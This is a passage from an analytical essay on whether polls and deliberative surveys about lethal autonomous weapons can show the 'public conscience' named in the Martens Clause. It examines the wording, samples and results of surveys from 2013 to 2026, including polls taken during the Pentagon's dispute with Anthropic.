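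The fifth premise is the weakest. "Human control" is a vague phrase, and a government can endorse it without supporting a ban. Only 26 states supported a ban in 2018, and one of them, China, wanted to ban using the weapons but not developing them. The number of governments on the side of conscience could therefore be 25, 26 or over 100, depending on what counts as an objection.

Human Rights Watch also gives no rule for what to do when polls, experts and governments disagree, though it ranks experts' statements above surveys. It urges states to voice their opposition "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". Moral norms often do grow this way, but a statement a government makes to build up public conscience is weaker evidence that the conscience was already there.

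### Public reasoning

Sparrow's 2017 article on the ICRC's blog distinguishes "the conscience of the public" from "the public conscience". The first is the sum of individual opinions that a poll measures, and the second is what people conclude after debating the matter in public. A participant in the 2013 exchange with Carpenter had similarly argued that what matters is "the common sense of the group", which individual opinions reflect only imperfectly.

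Besides the difficulty of polling the whole world, Sparrow had three objections to polls as a measure of public conscience. Answers change with the wording of a question. The weapons are still mostly hypothetical, and few people know enough about them for their answers to carry moral weight. And opinion can change so quickly that, if the law depended on it, nobody could say at a given moment what the law was.

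These objections differ in strength. Researchers have made some progress on global polling. *Navigating the Future of AI*, from Stanford's democracy research centre, CDDRL, mentions an exercise with more than 6,300 people in 32 countries, though the exercise was about bullying in virtual worlds and most countries did not take part. The objection about knowledge is stronger. Horowitz makes it too, and warns that many answers on autonomous weapons may be non-attitudes, which people with no settled view make up on the spot. The objection about change is weaker than it seems. Sudden swings would make the clause unworkable, but one would expect a conscience that learns to change slowly, and Horowitz's example of a shift over time is same-sex marriage.

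Sparrow argues that handing the question to experts would not solve the problem, because a majority of experts is still only a majority. People with a claim to expertise on the ethics of new weapons also tend to be citizens of the powerful countries that develop them, and are often close to the military. Sparrow worries that such experts will be too favorable toward the weapons, yet nearly all the experts Human Rights Watch cites opposed them, so the result depends on who counts as an expert.

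Sparrow bases his account of public conscience on theories of deliberative democracy. People who want to convince others have to give reasons, and a reason that appeals only to the speaker's own interest convinces few others. Argument therefore pushes people towards the common good, and the more perspectives it includes, the more confidence everyone can have in the conclusion. This kind of argument happens in courts and universities, among other places, which is why expert opinion often deserves extra weight. But powerful interests can distort the debate, so the wider public needs to check experts' conclusions.

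Asaro's account is similar. Human Rights Watch quotes Asaro as saying that the best place to look for the dictates of public conscience is the public forums where states and individuals try to articulate them. Asaro also includes scholarship, art, private reflection and collective action, which makes this account the broader of the two, since a film or protest march can express conscience without making an argument. Opinion research can help clarify which way the public conscience is leaning, but public attitudes are only one part of it.

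The deliberative account fits the words of the clause best. It explains how a public, and not only its members, can have a conscience, and why the result might bind people who disagree with it. But nobody can say when the debate is over. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, first in the UN Human Rights Council and then under the CCW, without agreeing on a rule. If public conscience is the conclusion of an inclusive debate, it may not have dictated anything yet. Sparrow, a founding member of the robot arms control committee and an opponent of these weapons, did not claim that it had.

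*War Algorithms in Modern Deliberative Democracies* proposes parliamentary technology assessment as a more practical way to discover the public conscience. These assessments inform legislators about the effects of a new technology, and some include consultations with ordinary citizens. Each would produce a written conclusion at a definite time, but only for one country.

### How a deliberative poll works

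Social scientists have a method that combines discussion with the sampling of an ordinary poll. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Fishkin and Luskin and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describe the procedure:

1. Researchers draw a random, representative sample of the population and ask its members about an issue.
2. They invite these people to meet, traditionally for a weekend, and send them a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. They also publish the briefing.
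3. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions for the experts.
4. Competing experts and politicians answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. The researchers put the original questions to the participants again and compare the answers.

Some deliberative polls add a control group, whose members answer the questions without deliberating. If the participants' views shift and the control group's do not, the discussion is a more likely cause than the week's news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes such a poll from October 2025, with 202 American participants and a national control group of 273.

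The Stanford lab holds that the changes in participants' opinions represent the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed. This is a prediction, since the wider public has not reached those conclusions, and on Sparrow's account a weekend with a few hundred people could only be a small part of the debate. The method also gives considerable power to whoever writes the briefing, because a slanted one would create a framing effect that lasts all weekend. Publishing the text and having outsiders check it reduces this risk.

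Researchers have held several deliberative polls on AI, but apparently none on autonomous weapons or any other military use. The American poll of 2025 covered algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. In Norway, a poll with a control group covered the use of AI in refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.

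The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports a November 2025 poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Companies such as Meta and Microsoft were involved in the poll. Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as a person's approval before the agent completes an action. Opponents of autonomous weapons also ask for human approval, though using AI for banking is very different from using it to kill.

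Support for AI rose after deliberation in the Norwegian poll, while support for nuclear weapons fell in the South Korean one. Deliberation evidently doesn't consistently turn people for or against a technology, so nobody can reliably predict how it would affect opinion on autonomous weapons.

For *When AI goes to war*, Perez Vallejos, Wortham and Miakinkov (2017) held two "youth juries" in Britain, each with 15 people aged 16 or 17. The jurors watched fictional news reports, one about Islamic State drones in Syria that picked their own targets and the other about humanoid robots fighting for the Ukrainian army. They then discussed who should control such machines and who should be responsible for what they do.

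Most jurors thought the risks outweighed the benefits, chiefly because people might lose control of the robots. But the juries reached no firm moral consensus, and some jurors accepted the weapons as a way to save lives. Jurors kept raising the fear that robots would try to destroy humanity, although neither the invented reports nor the researchers had suggested it. The researchers traced this fear to popular culture, and discussion alone did not correct the ideas that jurors had taken from films. The study cannot show what a population would think, because it had only 30 participants, all teenagers, and the facilitator raised the dangers of hacking and malfunction.

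The other study has a much larger sample, but its participants did not discuss the issue. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 American adults after giving them background information and arguments for and against, all reviewed by experts from each side. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to enforce it. Support was almost the same among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

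*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation, applies the method to a proposal to test civilian AI systems before their release. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, before giving their own view. The first argument in favour convinced 83% and the first against convinced 60%, so at least four in ten respondents found both convincing. They may have been weighing the two sides or tending to agree with whatever they had just read.

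This survey is the closest to an informed poll on autonomous weapons, and it gives opponents better support than a baseline question could. It still falls short of a deliberative poll, because respondents came from opt-in online panels, spent about 20 minutes on the whole survey, and did not talk to anyone. The questionnaire also mentioned early on that criminals or other "bad actors" might use AI to take control of military weapons, which may have influenced later answers. A person may also want a treaty because it would restrain Russia and China, without thinking the weapons are wrong.

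### A majority that wants to protect its own soldiers

Suppose that most people in a country accept an autonomous weapon because it would spare their own soldiers. The case is realistic, since supporters in Carpenter's survey usually gave this reason. The four accounts lead to different conclusions about it.

If a poll finds that most people in one country approve of using an autonomous weapon against another country, and majority opinion counts, then the weapon is acceptable to the public conscience, at least in that country. This fits poorly with the purpose of the Martens Clause, which protects civilians and combatants on all sides. The people the weapon would attack need that protection, but the poll did not include them. A survey of both countries would include them, but then the larger population would decide the result.

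If the majority's reason is practical, as Carpenter argues, it does not show what conscience permits. It is harder to tell from this account what conscience forbids. Setting aside the supporters leaves the opponents' moral objections, but these may come from a small minority, and it would be odd to call their view the conscience of the public. The supporters' reason could also be seen as moral, since a government has duties to the people it sends to fight. One of the British jurors argued that a robot is replaceable, while a dead soldier's "life is over".

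A survey could help separate these motives by asking the same people whether the enemy may use the weapon against their own country's troops. Anyone who believes in a general duty to keep soldiers out of danger should say yes, so those who say no are defending their own side's advantage, even if they are sincere.

Millar and Moon's *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* draws on moral psychology to argue that polls on public conscience should ask about the nature of autonomous weapons, not specific uses. Such polls would suit the question of whether a weapon is wrong in itself. But they would miss people who object only to some uses, and this matters because the laws of war mostly regulate how armies use weapons.

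Human Rights Watch's approach would consider the poll alongside the views of experts and other governments. If they opposed the weapon, their views would probably prevail, since the organisation already treats polls as weaker evidence. It would then conclude that the public conscience opposes a weapon most people in the country accept. That may be right, but the quality of the experts' reasons would have to justify it, not the number of letters and signatures.

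Under Sparrow's account, the majority's reason would have to survive a debate that included the other side. "It protects our soldiers" would not persuade the people the weapon is aimed at. "It would keep all soldiers out of danger" might, though opponents could reply that robots could make wars easier to start. The account therefore does not rule out the weapon in advance, but it explains why the majority's own reason is not enough. It also shows a limit of deliberative polls, because a poll of only one country's citizens would leave out the people with the most to lose.

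### Four tests for the evidence

Polls can be evidence of public conscience even if it is more than the sum of individual opinions. The strength of this evidence depends on four features of the opposition the polls measure.

Public opposition to autonomous weapons reflects public conscience only if it is moral, meaning that respondents object because they think the weapons are wrong, and not only because the weapons might fail or fall into the wrong hands. Asking respondents to explain their objections in their own words can help show this, as can asking whether they object to their own army using the weapons as well as the enemy.

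An opinion must be widespread to count as a dictate of public conscience. The Martens Clause sets no percentage, but a dictate that protects people everywhere needs more support than a narrow majority in a few rich countries. Opinion matters both in the countries building the weapons and in the countries where armies are likely to use them, since their people have opposing interests.

Public opinion must be stable to count as public conscience, and no single poll can show that it is. The result should hold when a different pollster words the question differently, and it should hold for years. A gradual move in one direction would weaken the case less than repeated reversals would.

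To count as public conscience, an opinion must be informed, meaning that it persists after people learn what the weapons do and hear the best case for them. Carpenter's "gut sense" can meet this test, because a person may feel the same revulsion after learning the facts and still have no argument to offer. The test does exclude a fear of machines that plot against humanity. Information often changes people's answers, as it did in the Norwegian and South Korean polls, so the stability of uninformed opinion is weak evidence of public conscience. The best evidence would be a series of deliberative polls on autonomous weapons, in several countries and over several years.

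## What have polls on autonomous weapons found?

Most polls on autonomous weapons have found more opponents than supporters, but pollsters have asked different questions. Some asked how people feel about the weapons, and others whether governments should ban them. In 2026 a few asked whether an AI company may refuse to let the military use its products in such weapons. Someone can oppose the weapons and still doubt that a ban would work, so an answer to one question is only a rough guide to the others. Who commissioned a poll also matters, because the client usually has a say in the questions and chooses which result to publicise. Campaigners and advocacy groups commissioned many of these polls.

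### Feelings about the weapons

YouGov put Carpenter's questions to 1,000 Americans from 10 to 12 May 2013, and Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* gives the wording. Respondents read that a person controls a drone remotely, but that some countries were working on weapons that could choose a target and fire "without a human in the loop". They were then asked how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war. In response, 55% were opposed (39% strongly and 16% somewhat), 26% were in favour (10% strongly), and 18% were not sure. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by almost four to one, which is better evidence of conviction than the 55% alone.

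Carpenter set out to test whether the campaign's phrase "killer robots" affected people's feelings, but the main question compared "robotic weapons" with "lethal robots". "Killer robots" appeared only in a second question, as part of the campaign's name. Both halves of the sample had also just read that the weapons fire without a human in the loop, so the label gave them little new information. The two halves gave nearly identical answers, which is therefore better evidence about "lethal robots" than about "killer robots".

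The polling company Ipsos ran the largest surveys, questioning members of its online panels in many countries in January 2017, late 2018 and the winter of 2020–21. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the last two. In both, respondents read that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons, which could pick targets and attack them "without human intervention". They also read that people choose the targets of today's drones. Ipsos then asked how they felt about using autonomous weapons in war.

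In late 2018, 61% of 18,795 adults in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, 22% supported them and 17% were unsure, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). Two years later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported 62% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure across 28 countries. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61% opposed in the same survey. The country figures in the campaign's *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* average 61.4%, so the difference probably comes from rounding or from how each organisation combined the countries.

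The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank at the University of British Columbia, put a survey online in 14 languages and let anyone answer. When the initiative published *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), 1,002 people from 54 countries had responded. Five countries supplied 583 of them, so the other 49 averaged fewer than nine each. People who seek out a survey on robot ethics are also likely to care more about the subject than most. The researchers acknowledged on Robohub, a robotics news site, that they had not collected representative numbers from every country, but they still announced a "global majority" for a ban in the same post.

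The most general question in that survey asked whether weapons that make life-and-death decisions without a human operator should "be developed or used". Of the 915 people who answered, 56% said no and 10% would allow both defensive and offensive use. Another 29% said either that countries should develop the weapons but never use them or that they should use them only for defence. The initiative also reported that 85% opposed offensive use, but this figure adds the 29% to the 56%, so it includes people who would accept the weapons in some role.

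In a 2025 US survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, 48% opposed the United States developing "AI-enabled autonomous weapons" for conflicts with other countries and 39% were in favour. Support rose to 53% in a scenario where other nations developed the weapons first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that US defence officials describe the competition with China in the same terms. Gallup asked about developing the weapons rather than using them, which may partly explain why opposition was lower than in most other polls.

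### Who opposes them most

Opinion varies widely between countries. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, opposition was highest in Turkey (78%), South Korea (74%) and Hungary (74%). India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, by 50% to 37%, and Israel was evenly split at 41% each. In the 2020 survey, India was again the exception, with 56% in favour. France was the only other country where opposition was below 50%, partly because 30% of French respondents were unsure.

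The campaign drew attention to majorities against the weapons in five countries that it described as most active in developing them: Russia (58%), the United Kingdom (56%), the United States (55%), China (53%) and Israel (53%). This is a fair point, because these governments cannot claim that their own citizens want the weapons. But opposition is somewhat weaker in these countries, where it would matter most to a treaty. All five figures are below the average for the 28 countries surveyed, and their mean of 55% is about six points below it.

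Sex and age make a modest difference. In 2020, 63% of women and 60% of men opposed the weapons. Support differed more, at 17% of women and 26% of men, because more women were unsure. Opposition rose from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74. The American gap in support was much wider in 2017, at 45% of men and 23% of women, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. The direction of the difference between the sexes is not consistent, since Carpenter had found American men slightly more likely than women to be opposed.

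Carpenter also reported on Duck of Minerva that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, even though supporters usually say the weapons would protect those troops. But only about half a percent of American adults are on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 should include about five. The finding that veterans and military families are more opposed than other Americans deserves more weight because it rests on larger groups.

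### The reasons people gave

Carpenter sorted respondents' comments by theme for Good Authority, and three of the four most common themes among opponents were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". One respondent wrote that killing "should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack". Others said that a person who kills knows they are hurting someone, or that a country that removes people from the decision is avoiding responsibility for the harm. Some gave no reason beyond disgust or fear, and called the idea creepy or sick.

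The practical objections were about hackers, malfunctions and a future American government turning the weapons on its own citizens. Only a very small number mentioned a robot uprising. The comments suggest that public concern did not come from science fiction, at least in the United States in 2013, although opponents of a ban had argued that it did. Carpenter also found almost no one who thought that autonomous weapons might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do, which some defenders of the weapons consider the best moral argument for them.

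Respondents chose their own words, which is a strength of this evidence, but one researcher decided what counted as a moral reason. Carpenter had coded about half of the comments by the first report and described being new to survey research. Neither post mentions a second reader independently sorting the comments, the usual check on such judgments.

Ipsos asked opponents of the weapons to choose their concerns from a fixed list, and they could choose more than one. In 2018, 66% chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54% chose lack of accountability, 45% technical failures, 21% illegality and 10% cost. The 2020 results were similar, with 66% again choosing the moral reason. People can tick a moral reason on a list more easily than they can think of one, so these figures probably overstate how many opponents had it in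 mind beforehand.

The 66% is a share of opponents, who were 61% of all respondents in 2018, so about 40% of the whole sample (0.66 × 0.61) chose the moral reason that machines should not be allowed to kill. For anyone who thinks that only moral beliefs count towards public conscience, this is the more relevant number, and it is not a majority. Opponents' reasons also differed between countries with similar levels of opposition. In Hungary 81% of opponents chose the moral reason (about 60% of the whole sample), compared with 54% in Turkey (about 42%). Ipsos did not offer supporters a list of reasons, so the survey does not show whether they also thought their position was the moral one.

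The Open Roboethics survey asked people to choose one main reason for rejecting the weapons. The options included the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, the danger of the technology falling into the wrong hands, and doubts about its reliability. No reason received more than 34% of the answers, so a majority against the weapons may consist of several minorities with different objections.

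### Support for a ban

Questions about a ban usually get more agreement than questions about the weapons themselves. In an October 2019 poll, also paid for by the campaign, YouGov asked people in ten European countries, eight of them in the EU, whether their country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch reported that 73% said yes, 13% said no, and 14% were unsure or preferred not to answer. Support ranged from 60% in Finland, where 28% did not know, to 81% in Ireland.

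Six of these countries (Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) had also taken part in the Ipsos survey ten months earlier. On average across the six, 67% opposed the use of the weapons in the Ipsos survey, and 75% wanted their country to work for a ban in the YouGov poll. The polls came from different companies, so the comparison is loose. But the gap makes sense, because working towards a ban is easy to approve of, and even someone who doesn't mind the weapons may prefer a world in which no rival has them.

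Carpenter's second question did not show the same gap. It described citizen groups campaigning for a treaty that would require human involvement "in all decisions to take human life". Of those polled, 53% supported the campaign, about the same as the share opposed to the weapons. The campaign was only weeks old, and 28% were unsure about it. Another 19% opposed it, fewer than the 26% who favoured the weapons.

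The Open Roboethics initiative's best-known result came from a question that assumed a ban. It asked respondents which types of weapon they felt "most strongly should be banned", if certain types were to be. The options were air, sea or land weapons, all of them, or none. Of the 957 who answered, 67% chose all and 14% chose none. The question had no suitable answer for people who were undecided about a ban, which is probably one reason why the 67% is 11 points higher than the 56% who said later in the same survey that the weapons should not be developed or used. Millar and Moon, who worked on the survey, warned in their own review of the early polls that the framing of a question could bias the results.

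Support for a treaty was also high among Americans whom the University of Maryland briefed on both sides of the issue. According to CISSM, a security-studies centre at the university, 74% were in favour in 2025, down from 81% a year earlier.

### Polls during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave the AI company Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the models be used in fully autonomous weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans. By early March the Pentagon had formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Several organisations ran polls within about two weeks.

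Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 1,976 American adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% wanted a person to make the final decision on every use of lethal force. While 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even the research.

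62% were against deployment, but only about a fifth of that group objected to research. This is a problem for anyone who cites such polls in favour of a treaty that also bans development. Respondents might accept research but not the production of a finished weapon, and the Gallup result, in which 48% opposed development, suggests that many people do make this distinction. A poll would have to describe the stages of development to find out where they separate the two.

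Morning Consult questioned 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation is a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy and had taken a side in the dispute. Asked whether AI weapons should ever be free to decide "on their own" to kill someone in war, 57% of respondents said no, 29% said yes and 14% were unsure. In the same poll, 73% wanted a human operator to give approval before an AI-powered system could use lethal force, and 12% opposed this.

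The two results are hard to reconcile, because a weapon that needs a person's approval for every killing cannot decide on its own to kill. Yet the number of people who accepted autonomous weapons was twice the number who opposed the approval rule, which would exclude them. Some respondents may have wanted approval as a rule and autonomy as an exception, since the question asked whether the weapons should "ever" be allowed. Others may have tended to agree with whatever they read. The headline of the press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) used "three quarters", not the 57%.

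Other polls covered the dispute itself. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,563 adults for *The Economist* on 6–9 March, 44% said that AI companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their tools, 25% said that the military should be able to use them any way it wants, and 32% were unsure. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) found that 53% of 1,251 likely voters did not think the government should be able to compel companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47% of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth.

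These answers are poor evidence of what people think about autonomous weapons. In the Change Research survey, 78% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic, yet in the ITIF survey 81% of each party wanted a human to make the final decision about lethal force. Party loyalty and views about contractors evidently shaped opinion on the dispute. One Trump voter compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers from using its forks with their right hand. In the ITIF survey, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

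In April, YouGov asked adults whether they agreed with 22 statements that the defence software company Palantir had posted online. One begins "The question is not whether AI weapons will be built" and adds that America's adversaries will not wait. YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) reports that 60% of 1,120 adults agreed with it, 12% disagreed and 29% were unsure. This need not contradict the other polls, because the statement does not mention autonomy, and a person can expect someone to build a weapon while thinking it wrong to use it. More respondents agreed than disagreed with 20 of the 22 statements, on subjects as different as smartphones and religion, which suggests that many tended to agree by default.

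### The polls side by side

The table covers the polls that asked about autonomous weapons or a ban on them. "Against" means opposed to the weapons or in favour of a ban.

| Date | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | Against | For | Unsure or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | YouGov for Carpenter | 1,000 US adults | The trend towards using the weapons in war | 55% | 26% | 18% |
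| May 2013 | YouGov for Carpenter | Same | A campaign for a treaty | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 2015 | Open Roboethics initiative | 957 volunteers | Which types to ban, if any | 67% (all) | 14% (none) | 19% (one type) |
| 2015 | Open Roboethics initiative | 915 volunteers | Developing or using the weapons | 56% | 39% (in some form) | 5% |
| January 2017 | Ipsos | 23 countries | Use in war | 56% | 24% | 19% |
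| Nov–Dec 2018 | Ipsos for the campaign | 18,795 adults, 26 countries | Use in war | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| October 2019 | YouGov for the campaign | 10 European countries | Own country working for a ban | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Nov 2020–Jan 2021 | Ipsos for the campaign | 20,505 adults, 28 countries | Use in war | 61% or 62% | 21% | 17% |
| July–Aug 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 US adults, briefed on both sides | A treaty and an agency to enforce it | 74% | – | – |
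| 2025 | Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults | US development of the weapons | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| February 2026 | Morning Consult for ITIF | 1,976 US adults | Deploying the weapons | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| March 2026 | Morning Consult for Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 US adults | Weapons ever deciding to kill on their own | 57% | 29% | 14% |

### People who are unsure

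Human Rights Watch reported the 2020 survey in two ways. Of all respondents, 62% opposed the weapons, but "of those with a firm opinion" 75% did. The larger number comes from leaving out the 17% who were unsure and dividing the opponents by everyone who remains:

62 ÷ (62 + 21) = 62 ÷ 83 ≈ 0.75

The calculation is correct, and Human Rights Watch explained what the number meant, but a reader who remembers only "75% opposed" will have the wrong idea of the survey. Using 75% to estimate what the whole public would think after making up its mind means assuming that the unsure would split in the same proportions as everyone else. If they all came to support the weapons, opposition would stay at 62%, and if they all came to oppose them, it would reach 79%.

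Leaving out unsure respondents can also change how countries rank. In 2018, 48% of Japanese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 62% of Poles. But only 14% of the Japanese supported them and the rest were unsure, so among respondents with an opinion, 77% of the Japanese and 74% of the Poles were opposed. By this measure Japan seems more opposed than Poland, although most Japanese respondents did not say they opposed the weapons.

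There is some evidence that people who are unsure lean against autonomous weapons. Carpenter read the comments of people who had answered "not sure" in 2013 and found that many had serious reservations. One said they did not know enough to have a full opinion, but the weapons sounded "like something I would oppose". If these comments are typical, leaving out the unsure understates how many people have doubts. It would still be a mistake to count them as opponents, because a person who asks for more information has not yet reached a conclusion, and a dictate of conscience presumably requires one.

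### Whether opposition has grown

When the 2018 results came out, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, said that public sentiment was "hardening" against the weapons. The campaign later stressed that opposition had risen from 56% in 2017 to 62% in 2020. Nearly all of that rise took place between the January 2017 and late 2018 surveys.

The rise probably isn't due to changes in the list of countries, which had little effect on the average. Ipsos added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands in 2018, then Norway and Switzerland in 2020. The 23 countries common to all three surveys average 61% in both 2018 and 2020, the same as the full lists. The 2017 country figures in this table are the 2018 results minus the changes that Human Rights Watch reported.

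| Share opposed | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 60% | 53% |
| Turkey | 57% | 78% | 73% |
| France | 46% | 59% | 47% |
| South Korea | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| Poland | 49% | 62% | 65% |
| Brazil | 52% | 46% | 62% |
| Russia | 69% | 59% | 58% |
| United States | 45% | 52% | 55% |
| Average of the 23 countries in all three surveys | 56% | 61% | 61% |

Some countries' figures swing implausibly between polls. The average rose five points, and six countries (China, Turkey, France, Poland, Hungary and South Korea) account for about four of them. In France, opposition rose 13 points in under two years and then fell 12. In 2018, Ipsos put the uncertainty of a 1,000-person country sample at about five points. The uncertainty of a change between two such samples is √(5² + 5²), or about seven points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the French figures. Events, the make-up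 of the panel or the translation of the question might explain them. Since a country's figure can move by more than ten points without a lasting change of opinion, a five-point rise in the average is hard to interpret.

The question may have changed as well. Human Rights Watch wrote that the 2018 question "slightly revises" the earlier one, but Ipsos stated in 2021 that respondents to all three surveys read the same text. Ipsos's 2017 release refers to "autonomous weapons systems", without the word "lethal" that appears in the later question. If Ipsos added that word in 2018, it could account for some of the rise. Carpenter's label test cannot rule this out because it was too small to detect a five-point effect. The 2017 release is also inconsistent about sample size, reporting 11,500 respondents but listing 24 countries with samples of at least about 500 each, which would total 12,000 or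 more.

The comparison of 2018 with 2020 also has smaller problems. Ipsos raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74, and older people are more opposed, so this probably added a little to the later figure. The campaign named Brazil (up 16 points), Israel (up 12) and Japan (up 11) as the countries with the biggest increases in opposition. It did not mention that opposition had fallen by 12 points in France and by 9 in both South Korea and the Netherlands. Opposition rose in 13 of the 26 countries, which is what one would expect if nothing had changed.

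The next large Ipsos survey, sponsored by the philanthropic fund Lex International, polled 20,025 adults in 27 countries from 20 September to 4 October 2024. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes the method but gives no percentages. Ipsos says the survey measured support for "the development and use" of the weapons, while the earlier surveys asked only about their use in war. The Open Roboethics and ITIF results show that people distinguish between development and use, so a difference of a few points from the 2020 figure would not establish a trend. The countries are the same as in the campaign's 2020 survey, except that Russia is missing. Without Russia the 2020 average stays at about 61%, but the series no longer covers opinion in one of the states that most firmly oppose a treaty.

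The American figures cover the longest period. Opposition was 55% in Carpenter's 2013 poll, 45%, 52% and 55% in the three Ipsos surveys, 48% in Gallup's 2025 survey and 57% in March 2026. The questions differ too much to reveal a shift of a few points, but a large shift would probably have been visible. This stability is notable because the weapons were largely hypothetical in 2013 and have since appeared in conflicts.

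The only sign of a decline is the seven-point fall in support for a treaty in the Maryland surveys. The margin of error for the 2025 sample is about 2.5 points, so if the 2024 sample was of similar size, sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

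## How much do the answers change with the wording of the question?

Carpenter's 2013 survey found almost no difference between answers about "robotic weapons" and answers about "lethal robots", but a new name gives people no new reason to favour or oppose a weapon. In 2015 Horowitz ran two survey experiments on Americans, published the next year in *Research & Politics*, to see how answers change when the question does give a reason. Support for autonomous weapons rose when the question presented them as useful. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause. Carpenter rejected both the method and the conclusion.

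The dispute matters when people cite a poll as evidence of public conscience, because if adding a sentence to the question can produce a different majority, no single majority can establish what conscience dictates.

### The nuclear experiment that Horowitz followed

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, attributes this partly to a taboo, a prohibition so strong that breaking it is almost unthinkable. A taboo should hold even when breaking it would bring an advantage. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans held this taboo.

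Respondents read news stories about an invented crisis and said whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike. In one story, al-Qaeda had a nuclear laboratory in Syria (Erik Voeten's summary of an early draft, *Americans don't think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo*, Washington Monthly, 2011). The researchers gave randomly chosen groups different odds of success. When both strikes had a 90% chance of working, people preferred the conventional one by roughly four to one, Press told Pacific Standard (*How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*). When the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, a small majority preferred the nuclear one, and at 45% that majority was larger.

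Most of those who still chose the conventional strike were mainly worried about setting a precedent that other countries might follow, rather than about whether nuclear weapons are wrong. In a talk summarised in the Strauss Center's *Atomic Attitudes* (2011), Valentino added that people voiced fewer ethical concerns about nuclear weapons as the weapons became more useful, which makes the moral part of an opinion hard to separate from the practical part.

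The answers also depended on the verb in the question. In one version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians instead of 100. A reader quoting the study on Duck of Minerva pointed out that 39% preferred the nuclear strike in this version, but 52% were willing to approve it. The gap makes sense because people can approve a decision they would not have made themselves.

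Later work suggests that people consider more than usefulness. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge strikes that differed in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use*, the type of weapon mattered even when the expected deaths and chance of success were the same. Respondents also preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed.

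### What Horowitz asked

Horowitz's baseline question, which Millar and Moon reproduce, contrasted drones under human control with systems that can make targeting and firing decisions by themselves. It then asked whether respondents approved or disapproved of the United States developing such systems.

In the first of the two experiments, four more versions began with the same description and added a condition. Two said the weapons would protect American personnel, for example on ships and bases, and the other two were about attacks. In each pair, one version described the weapons as more effective than the alternatives and the other described them as no more effective. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of the weapons' purpose from that of their effectiveness.

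Horowitz's respondents were a convenience sample, recruited because they were easy to reach and not chosen to resemble the country. Carpenter gives the baseline result as 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Opposition was seven points lower than in Carpenter's own poll, and support was 12 points higher. The sample may explain some of the difference, but so may the question, since Carpenter had asked about the trend towards using the weapons and Horowitz asked about developing them. Ten years later, Gallup also asked about American development and got almost exactly Horowitz's result.

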